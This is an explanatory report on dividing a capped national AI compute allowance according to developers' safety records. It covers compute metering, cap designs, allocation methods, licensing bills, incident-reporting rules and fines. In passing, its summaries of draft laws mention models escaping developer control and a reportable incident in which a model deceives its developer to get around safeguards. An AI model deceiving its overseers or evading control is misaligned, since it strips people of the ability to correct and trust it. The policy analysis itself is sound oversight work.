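# Making Shares of a Capped National Compute Allowance Depend on Developers' Safety Practices

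## What is a national compute allowance, and how could it be divided?

A national compute allowance is the total computing power that a country may use for advanced AI under a limit set by a treaty or by its own law. A public body, the allocator, decides each AI developer's share of that total. It could sell the shares or give them to the companies that used the most computing power last year. It could also base them on safety, judged by how well each developer tests its models, guards them against theft and reports incidents.

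No country appears to have such a cap in force as of October 2026. Governments do subsidize compute and restrict exports of AI chips, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and the European Union's AI Act uses a count of computing operations to help monitor risky models. None of these measures limits the total compute that a country's own developers may use. In January 2026, Bornstein and Bedi wrote in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that market-based methods of governing AI were missing from both research and public debate. Evidence on how conditional shares would work therefore has to come from proposals, from AI laws that impose similar duties without a cap, and from other scarce rights, such as broadcast licenses, that governments have awarded on merit or conduct.

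### Counting compute

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. Training one of the largest models takes nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, based on Bornstein and Bedi's figures. Running a finished model, called inference, also uses compute. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average exchange with a model of half a trillion parameters takes 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At the 2.5 billion prompts a day that OpenAI was handling in 2025, that comes to about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. This figure is rough, because the model size is an assumption and newer "reasoning" models use more, but it puts a year of one popular service in the same range as a very large training run.

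Chips differ in speed, so proposals often count hardware in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip, and a chip twice as fast counts as two. It is a sensible unit because much of the industry has used it or closely related chips. The think tank IFP reports that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of that generation.

Converting a number of chips into FLOP depends on how the chips' speed is rated. Bornstein and Bedi rate the H100 at 133.8 trillion operations a second. Other calculations use about 10¹⁵, some seven times more, probably because they count the chip's dedicated circuits for the matrix arithmetic that AI relies on. Running at half their rated speed, 100,000 H100s would take under eight months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP on the higher rating and almost five years on the lower one. A law that rationed compute in FLOP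 would have to specify the rating method first, or developers would keep disputing it.

Rationing compute is feasible, and much easier than rationing the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that set compute apart. Large AI data centers are easy to detect because they need thousands of special chips and a great deal of electricity. Owners can physically prevent others from using their chips. The operations chips perform can be measured and reported. Finally, only a few companies design and make the chips, so a government has few companies to monitor.

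The chips themselves might do some of the metering. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes hardware that would perform only a licensed amount of computation before the user needed new permission. If each licensed amount is small, withholding the next one works as an off switch. An allocator could then enforce a developer's share directly instead of checking its usage at the end of the year.

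The number of operations a developer uses is an imperfect measure of danger, though. Sastry and colleagues warn that some narrow models with dangerous abilities need little compute, and that better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount. A fixed allowance would therefore let developers build more capable models each year.

### Limits on a model, on a stock of chips and on yearly use

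People use the word "cap" for quite different rules. A cap on a single training run limits how much compute may go into one model. Every developer can train up to that limit, and one developer's training doesn't reduce what others may use. A cap on a country's stock limits how many chips may exist there, so a large data center for one company leaves less room for others. A cap on yearly use limits how many operations, or how much electricity, all the country's developers together may use for AI in a year.

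Only the stock cap and the yearly cap create a national compute allowance, because only they set a total to divide. Under a stock cap, inspectors can count the hardware by visiting buildings, but taking away a company's share means switching off or moving hardware it has already paid for. A yearly cap resets each January, so the allocator can revise shares then. But it requires constant metering, and it leaves idle chips that a company or a government could switch on if the agreement collapsed.

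### The caps on the table

The largest proposal by far is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in July 2026. They recommend its central path, "Plan A", but don't predict it will happen. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace existing chips and move nearly all of them into licensed data centers that the other country's auditors can inspect. The forecasters think 98.5% of existing chips could be found this way.

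The plan also sets national caps. Total production of robots and compute may grow no more than fourfold a year, and the US cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. At the $30,000 that Bornstein and Bedi give as the price of an H100, 5 billion of them would cost $150 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. The cap therefore makes sense only within the scenario, where AI has already set off explosive growth, and is little guide to what a cap in the next few years would look like. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, mention a limit of one doubling a year. They may mean economic growth, which is around 85% a year by 2032–33 in the scenario, rather than growth in chip production.

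The cap could also expand to cover ordinary consumer hardware, which is too weak and scattered to matter much at first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if consumer production were on course to roughly double, Plan A's writers would consider capping it or redesigning the chips so that they cannot train AI.

Within each country, the plan divides the total by auctioning permits to build compute. Holders can trade the permits freely, and the auction revenue goes to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) shows that this amounts to a tax on chips and robots that pays for a basic income. The permits are harder to dodge than an ordinary tax because a company must buy them before it builds, but a small group still owns the chips.

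Plan A addresses safety separately, through the monitored data centers and a ceiling on how capable models may be. The auction itself does not reward caution, so a company that only meets the minimum safety requirements can outbid one that far exceeds them if it has more money.

Bornstein and Bedi worry instead that the race for scale wastes energy and shuts out universities and small firms. They would put a yearly limit on the electricity companies use for inference, but not for training, because they think a cap on training would harm research. Companies would get their allowances free, to discourage them from moving abroad, and could sell or save what they did not use. A company's allowance would be *A* = *O* × *B* × *C*, where *O* is its output in FLOP, *B* is a benchmark for the electricity one FLOP should need, and *C* is an adjustment for the individual company. A company that needs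 less electricity per FLOP than the benchmark would have allowances to sell.

The formula does not guarantee a fixed national total. *O* is a company's actual output, regardless of what its rivals produce, so if every company doubles its output, the formula doubles the allowances. The benchmark is supposed to tighten over time, but the allocator would still have to scale down every award to keep to a fixed total. In describing existing emissions schemes, the two researchers suggest setting the adjustment *C* below 1 for companies that broke the rules the year before or abused a monopoly. *C* could also depend on a developer's safety record.

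Aguirre's limits apply to each system. He would cap the total compute behind any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed of any system at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the full speed of about 100,000 H100s on the higher rating. Developers would have to report systems starting at 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He would also add licenses for powerful models, but his compute limits create no national total to divide, because any number of companies could each train a model up to the limit. Plan A's 5 billion chips, running at half speed for a year, could supply enough compute for nearly 80,000 training runs of that size. Someone worried mainly about a country's total AI capacity, rather than one enormous model, would therefore want a national cap.

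### Ways to divide a fixed quantity

Governments have only so many ways of dividing something scarce:

- An allocator can sell shares, usually by auction. Compute then goes to whoever will pay most, and the public gets the money.
- It can go by past use, a method known as grandfathering. Each company receives a fraction of what it used in some earlier period, so newcomers get little or nothing. Benchmarking, the method in Bornstein and Bedi's formula, softens this by multiplying output by a standard of efficiency.
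- A lottery gives every eligible applicant the same odds. It is hard to rig and pays no attention to merit.
- A panel of experts can compare applicants and choose. Experts can weigh things that no formula captures, and everything depends on their judgment and independence.
- Equal shares are the simplest. Bornstein and Bedi reject them because a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to turn many away while a small one had allowances to spare.
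- Conditions on conduct tie a share to what the developer does. A company earns its share, or a bigger one, by following certain practices, and can lose it by stopping.

Real schemes mix these methods. An allocator might admit only developers with good security and then hold an auction among them, or divide most of the allowance by past use and reserve a tenth for the developers with the best safety records.

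Whether companies may resell their shares matters about as much as the first division. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, finds that governments rarely use tradable permits outside environmental and natural-resource law, with taxi licenses, airport landing slots and liquor licenses among the exceptions. Tradable compute would be an unusual thing to create, and trading can undo a condition on conduct. Bornstein and Bedi's own model shows how. A company gets better results from more FLOP, with diminishing returns that depend on a constant *k*. It pays *a* for each FLOP and can buy or sell permits at a price of *b* per FLOP. Its best choice is to use

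*x* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1))

The company's initial allowance does not appear in that formula. With *k* = 1, *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.03, in arbitrary units, the company uses 5 units of compute, compared with 10 if there were no scheme. If the allocator gives it 8 units, it sells 3. If the allocator cuts its allowance to 2 for poor safety, it buys 3 and still uses 5, so the penalty costs it money but does not reduce its compute use.

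The model takes the permit price as given and assumes companies never run short of cash. In a real market, companies might run short, and rivals might refuse to sell them permits. Even so, an allocator that wants a safety failure to reduce a developer's compute would have to restrict who may hold permits or ban resale.

### What a cap does to a license

A license is permission that a company needs before it begins an activity and that the state can refuse or revoke. Most kinds of license are not limited in number. For example, everyone who passes the driving test can drive, so one driver loses nothing when another passes.

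This stops being true under a cap. Suppose three developers together want 200 units of compute in a country with an allowance of 100, and all three meet the safety standard. For simplicity, the allocator divides the 100 units in proportion to what each developer wants, though this is a poor rule in practice because it rewards exaggeration. Then developer B hides a serious incident, and the allocator suspends B.

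| Developer | Units wanted | License only | Cap of 100 | License only, B suspended | Cap of 100, B suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 67 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 100 | 120 | 100 |

Licensing alone requires only a safety test that developers must pass, but a cap also requires a rule for how much compute each passing developer gets. That rule could ignore safety beyond the pass mark or give larger shares to developers that do better.

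A cap also changes the effect of suspending B. Without a cap, A and C carry on as before and the country uses 80 fewer units. With a cap, A gains 27 units and C gains 13, so the country uses the same amount of compute as before. That may be a good result if A and C are more careful than B. But an allocator that wanted less AI activity after the incident would have to cancel B's units instead of redistributing them.

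A and C now gain from B's trouble, so they have a strong incentive to report B's lapses. This could help, since competitors often know where to look. But they have the same incentive to exaggerate the lapses, and to oppose B's return once it has fixed the problem. It also becomes harder for the allocator to be generous. A driving examiner can be kind to one driver without taking anything from the others, but if C earns 10 extra units for outstanding security, A and B must give up 10 between them, and both will want to see how the allocator worked out the score.

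## What have AI licensing proposals asked of developers?

To divide a national compute allowance according to safety, an allocator would first need a test of safety. Legislators, campaign groups and AI companies have been writing such tests since 2023, mostly without a cap in mind. Their drafts differ most in what happens to a developer that fails. A true license makes the developer wait for permission, which an official can refuse, while a disclosure law lets it go ahead if it publishes its safety plans. Several recent drafts fall in between, requiring no permission to start but allowing a cabinet secretary or a judge to stop a model that looks dangerous.

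### From licenses to disclosure

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the license. Two months later *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the most capable models. At a minimum, developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, base the release decision on the results, and monitor the model afterwards.

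Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing, published a short framework for a law that September. Under it, an independent body would license companies that built advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To hold a license, a company would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. An allocator could adopt these conditions directly, because the license depends on practices that a company has to keep up.

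Congress never turned the framework into law, and the states passed milder rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of rules up to June 2026, shows that the toughest state bills failed while those that mirrored existing company practice became law. California's SB 1047 is the best-known failure. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have put duties on companies that supply compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has a shutdown rule.

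The White House briefly moved closer to requiring a license in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the President's economic adviser, then said that the administration was studying a process that would allow the release of such models only after they were proven safe. An executive order in June made the process voluntary.

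Even without licensing, the government could still stop a model. According to CSIS, it used export controls on June 12 to cut off non-US citizens from Anthropic's two strongest models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government forced the company that month to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

### Proposals that let an official refuse

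The fullest version of the 2023 idea is ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short proposal from a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence. It would create an independent US regulator under commissioners from both parties, whom the President would nominate and the Senate confirm. The regulator would issue three kinds of license:

- Anyone who wants to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP needs a training license. The applicant submits a detailed plan for managing the risks, including how it would shut the system down.
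- Cloud companies and data centers that run faster than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s need a compute license. They must track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- Companies that build products on a licensed model need an application license. They declare the purpose and the sector, and approval is automatic if the product closely resembles one that already has a license.

These thresholds are low. The largest training runs now use nearly 100 times 10²⁵ FLOP. The data-center threshold is about 100 H100s at that chip's higher rating, or $3 million of hardware. Running at half speed, a site of that size would need more than six years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute license therefore covers many sites too small to train a licensed model alone. That makes sense if the worry is that a developer could spread one training run over many small sites. It would also give an allocator a good record of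 who holds the country's compute.

ControlAI's proposal adds outright bans. Developers could not build AI that surpasses humans at general tasks, or any system without a robust safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for its use. They also could not let AI systems improve or develop other AI systems. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that today's frontier models already write their own internal code, so this last ban would cover ordinary work at the leading companies. An expert board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. The proposal has no deadline for the regulator's decisions and no route of appeal, and both would matter a great deal to a company waiting to train.

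Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, has proposed licensing AI companies as well as their models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, a framework she released on October 1, 2026, but had not yet introduced as a bill. Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would decide on charters for smaller companies. Charters would need renewal every ten years. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before release.

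Jayapal would also let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Combining this rule with a cap would require deciding whether the developer or the chip owner holds a share, since they would be different companies. The framework does not yet define "AI company", so it's impossible to tell how many firms would need a charter.

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is weaker than their 2023 framework. The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that refused to take part, or to hand over material the department asked for, could not release its model. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release its model even if the model tested badly.

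### Licensed inspectors, unlicensed developers

The most detailed federal text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It followed a broader June draft, the Great American AI Act, which also covered areas such as workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with four colleagues. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and its duties increase with company size.

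At or before release, every developer of such a model must publish a report that covers the model's intended use and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment. The developer must also report serious incidents to the Commerce Department.

A developer counts as "large" if it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor to check every year that they do. At least every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the Commerce Department, they must send the department a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

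A developer counts as "very large" if it has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a federally licensed evaluator, who judges whether its precautions are good enough and reports at least every six months.

The full requirements apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and the spending test, so a newcomer that had spent $10 billion and earned almost nothing would have to submit only the model reports and incident reports.

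One clause of the bill resembles a license requirement but is closer to registration. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing a yearly statement and paying a fee. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing it.

The evaluators do need a license. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods to Commerce, which can refuse or revoke the license. Evaluators have good reason to be strict, because they can lose their license if models they verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless they had spotted the problem and the developer ignored their advice.

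Developers have more discretion over the evaluator's recommendations, because the text contains no general duty to carry them out, although Commerce could add one by regulation. A very large developer has 14 days to describe what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations. The evaluator then gives the developer its opinion of that answer, and the developer must include the opinion in its own report to Commerce. Commerce has 180 days after enactment to write the rules, and developers have a year from the first evaluator's license to hire an evaluator. If Commerce uses all 180 days, the first hiring deadline falls at least a year and a half after enactment.

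The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk of materially contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

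The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must then reach a decision within 30 days. The Secretary can issue a final order, which lasts 90 days, only while the provisional one is in force. If the developer waits until the tenth day and the hearing takes the full 30, the Secretary has five days left to issue the final order. The Secretary can renew it as often as needed but must make a new finding each time. The developer can challenge the final order in federal court, but it stays in force unless the judge suspends it.

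An emergency order stops a model but does not take away the developer's chips. The developer could move them to another project the next day, as long as the new model did not derive from the suspended one. Cutting the developer's compute share would slow all its AI projects.

The FRONTIER Act would also restrict an allocator. It would make the emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a model's development because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. An allocator could still cut a developer's share for late incident reports, but it could cut the share because of an imminent catastrophic risk only if the law creating the cap named the emergency section. The bill would also override state rules on transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so a state could not require its own safety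 certificate instead.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

By 2026 OpenAI was proposing a much weaker requirement than the license Altman had described three years earlier. Its June blueprint for a federal law would make developers submit frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI evaluation body, for testing before release. Khan notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up with releases.

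Delay would have the opposite effect under ControlAI's license, where a slow regulator would leave developers waiting. An allocator would likewise have to decide whether a developer kept its compute while a late safety review was finished.

OpenAI also proposes that large developers publish safety frameworks, hire independent auditors every year and remain liable for severe harms. Khan's main complaint is that the blueprint would replace state laws with federal ones even though nobody has yet agreed on how to measure some of the risks it names, such as loss of control or AI systems speeding up their own development. The blueprint doesn't define "severe risk" either, although several of its duties depend on the term. If Congress overrode the states before the federal tests existed, there could be years with neither state laws nor federal tests.

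Anthropic at first went further than OpenAI. Khan describes Anthropic's June framework as a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would make those powers harder to use than they would be under the June framework.

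According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the June framework covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Under the draft bill, covered developers would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and model reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review the developers regularly and tell Commerce about any imminent risk within 72 hours.

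The government could stop a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed so far has caused that much damage. A judge could still act on the risk before any damage happened.

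Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that critics found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist at Transformer, objected that evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves, and that blocking a model would be much harder. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

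According to CNA, Bullock also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier companies had done. Both judgments can be right, since the draft would require more than current federal law does and less than the bill already in the House.

Anthropic told lawmakers that the bill's wording about which other laws it would override was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. That would not resolve the critics' two main complaints. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and the developer then has to go to court, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the government to go to court first and make its case while the model keeps running.

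### Congress at the end of 2026

None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer without reaching the House floor, Saxena reported in September in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

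The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses and changed the bill's prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

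Two other efforts are at an earlier stage. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. On November 19, two Democrats and a Republican in the House published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

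CSIS found in June that lawmakers had abandoned shutdown powers. By November they were discussing them again, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas with emerging support in both parties. The law firm also warns that a Democratic Congress and a Republican White House make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. So far, President Trump has preferred the accord that he and the heads of leading AI and chip companies signed in September, which AP describes as voluntary.

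### Duties already in law

For now, the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, according to Tam's legal overview in *United States*. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, but neither requires an outside evaluation. CSIS notes that each bill included such a requirement at some stage before legislators removed it, so developers need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept the requirement in its SB 315, and annual independent audits begin there in 2028.

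Two other California bills deal with certifiers and auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteered, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model, but the Commission can later require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The EU also covers harms that American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

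ControlAI's licenses and Jayapal's charter are the only current texts that would let an official say no in advance on grounds of safety.

| Text | Who is covered | What a developer needs first | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI licenses | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP, data centers above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, products built on licensed models | A license | The regulator's expert board |
| Jayapal's charter | AI companies, not yet defined | A charter, and approval of each high-risk system | Federal officials, by refusing approval |
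| Risk Evaluation Act | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Participation in federal testing | Release is unlawful without participation |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Frontier models | Federal testing, unless the testers miss the deadline | CAISI has no such power |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | A published report; for large developers, also registration and a safety framework | The Secretary of Commerce |
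| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | Tests and a published safety plan | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework | No shutdown power |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or by designation | Notice to the Commission and an evaluation | The European Commission |

### What an allocator could borrow

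Few of these texts would create a license, but they contain many duties that an allocator could use as safety conditions. The duties cover evaluations, security and incident reporting, and are drafted much more precisely in some of these areas than in others.

Evaluation can mean that developers test their own models and publish the results, as in California and New York. It can also mean a yearly audit of whether a company followed its own safety framework, as in the FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's blueprint. Khan notes that such an audit does not test whether the company's published report is complete. If compute shares depended on this audit, a company could protect its share by promising less in its framework. The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators are more useful for setting shares because they judge whether the framework itself is adequate. However, their standard is loose, because two honest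 evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Khan raises the possibility of using government evaluators instead of a new private industry. She thinks they could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

Almost all the proposals include security requirements, usually in general terms. Of the nine sets of rules that CSIS compared, only an earlier Anthropic proposal had none. The FRONTIER Act requires a company's framework to explain how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering, but leaves any minimum standard to Commerce. ControlAI would have the regulator set standards for cybersecurity, physical security and insider threats. Its compute license also covers data centers, whose hardware records an allocator would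 need to measure developers' use of their shares.

Incident reporting has the clearest rules. New York allows 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the EU's code of practice also varies the deadline with severity. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours from the moment it has reason to believe that an incident has happened. It defines four kinds:

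- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration
- actual harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around safeguards, outside a test and in a way that materially raises the risk

Definitions like these are hard to write. Khan recalls that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents, and that four years later officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

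An allocator could easily check whether a developer's incident report arrived on time, but it would struggle to show the evidence to that developer's rivals. Under the FRONTIER Act, incident reports are confidential, and Commerce publishes only anonymous totals once a year. If the allocator cut developer B's share over an incident and gave the difference to A and C, neither the public nor the other developers could check whether the cut was fair.

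## Why tie safety to compute rather than to fines?

Every legal duty on developers needs a penalty to enforce it. California, New York and Illinois use fines. Under a national cap, an allocator could instead cut a developer's compute, which would hurt most developers far more than a fine.

The allocator could also act sooner than a regulator that relies on fines. A developer needs compute to train a model, so the allocator can withhold it before there is anything to release or steal. A fine comes after a violation, and paying it does not undo the training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or released it. Laws therefore use training compute as an early sign of risk.

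Developers also need new compute all the time. Belfield argues that they cannot stockpile advanced chips, because newer ones soon make the old ones uncompetitive. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts a data-center chip's working life at about four years. A developer that buys the same number of chips each year therefore has to replace a quarter of its stock annually to keep the total constant. Losing the right to buy for one year would leave it with three-quarters of its chips, all at least a year old, without anyone having to enter its buildings and switch anything off.

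A cap also makes each unit of compute more valuable. Without one, a company buys compute until the last unit is worth about what it costs, so losing a few units does it little harm. For example, with *k* = 1, the formula in Bornstein and Bedi's permit model fits a company whose results fall short of perfect by 1/*x* when it uses *x* units. If each unit costs 0.01, the company does best to buy 10. If it loses one of them (10%), its results worsen by 1/9 − 1/10, or about 0.011, but it saves 0.01, so it is only about 0.001 worse off.

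If a cap already holds the company to 5 units, a 10% cut worsens its results by 1/4.5 − 1/5, or 0.022, and saves it 0.005 on compute. The company's net loss is 0.017, about 15 times its loss without the cap.

### How large are the fines?

The state fines are small. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI laws, sets fines by severity, up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can collect them, by suing. Since the fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the fine for a single violation is less than 0.2% of a company's yearly revenue.

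New York's RAISE Act allows fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports the same amounts for Illinois's SB 315. An earlier version of the Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, would also fine a company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for running a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement.

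Lawyers disagree about whether such sums matter. *AI at the Frontier* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Data Privacy + Security Insider, calls California's $1 million "a high ceiling" that should encourage companies to comply. A 2025 New York Law Journal article calls the New York amounts "modest". That seems closer to the truth for companies of this size, although they could also lose customers because of a public lawsuit.

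The European Union can fine much more. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million.

A fine can also depend on compute. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have set penalties of up to 10% of compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

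To compare these penalties, suppose a developer has $10 billion in yearly revenue, spends $5 billion a year on compute, and spent $1 billion on its latest training run. It owns all its chips, which are H100s. The Institute for Progress estimates that an H100 data center costs about $45,000 per chip to build, or $11,250 a year over four years, plus roughly $550 a year for electricity. At those costs, the developer runs about 424,000 chips. A 10% cut would idle 42,400 of them, wasting $477 million a year in hardware costs and saving only $23 million in electricity.

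| Penalty | Maximum for this invented developer | Compared with its yearly compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.02% |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, one repeat violation | $3 million | 0.06% |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), first violation | $100 million | 2% |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 6% |
| Losing 10% of its compute for a year | $477 million | 9.5% |

California would have to prove 477 separate violations, each fined at the maximum, to match the loss from the cut. That loss could be larger, because a developer usually expects its chips to earn more than they cost. It could be smaller if the developer can lease the idle chips to whoever receives its units.

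A developer whose revenue is more than about three times its compute spending would lose more from the maximum EU fine than from idling a tenth of its chips. The size of the penalty alone is therefore a weak argument for tying safety to compute, since a legislature could raise the fines.

Legislatures have recently been lowering maximum fines. A California State Assembly analysis shows that SB 53 began with a maximum of $10 million. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to the current $1 million and $3 million. According to the New York Law Journal article, the governor pressed for the reduction. Developers would surely lobby against losing compute too.

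A developer with rich investors can pay almost any fine and carry on, but it cannot buy back lost compute if the total is capped and shares cannot be resold.

Losing compute would also slow a developer's safety work, though, and a developer short of compute may cut testing first. An allocator could reduce that danger by exempting compute used for safety tests, if it could identify that compute.

### Chips and power in exchange for oversight

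Two existing proposals also use access to compute as leverage, though neither depends on a national cap. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would give companies access to the newest AI chips only if they accepted government oversight. A company that refused could not assemble enough chips for a frontier training run.

He imagines the oversight growing stricter over time:

- Companies would notify the government before a frontier training run. Later they might have to submit a safety case, and eventually wait for approval, as they do for rocket launches.
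- They would protect their models to rising security standards. Belfield cites a five-level scale from the research organization RAND, on which no AI company met even the third level in 2024.
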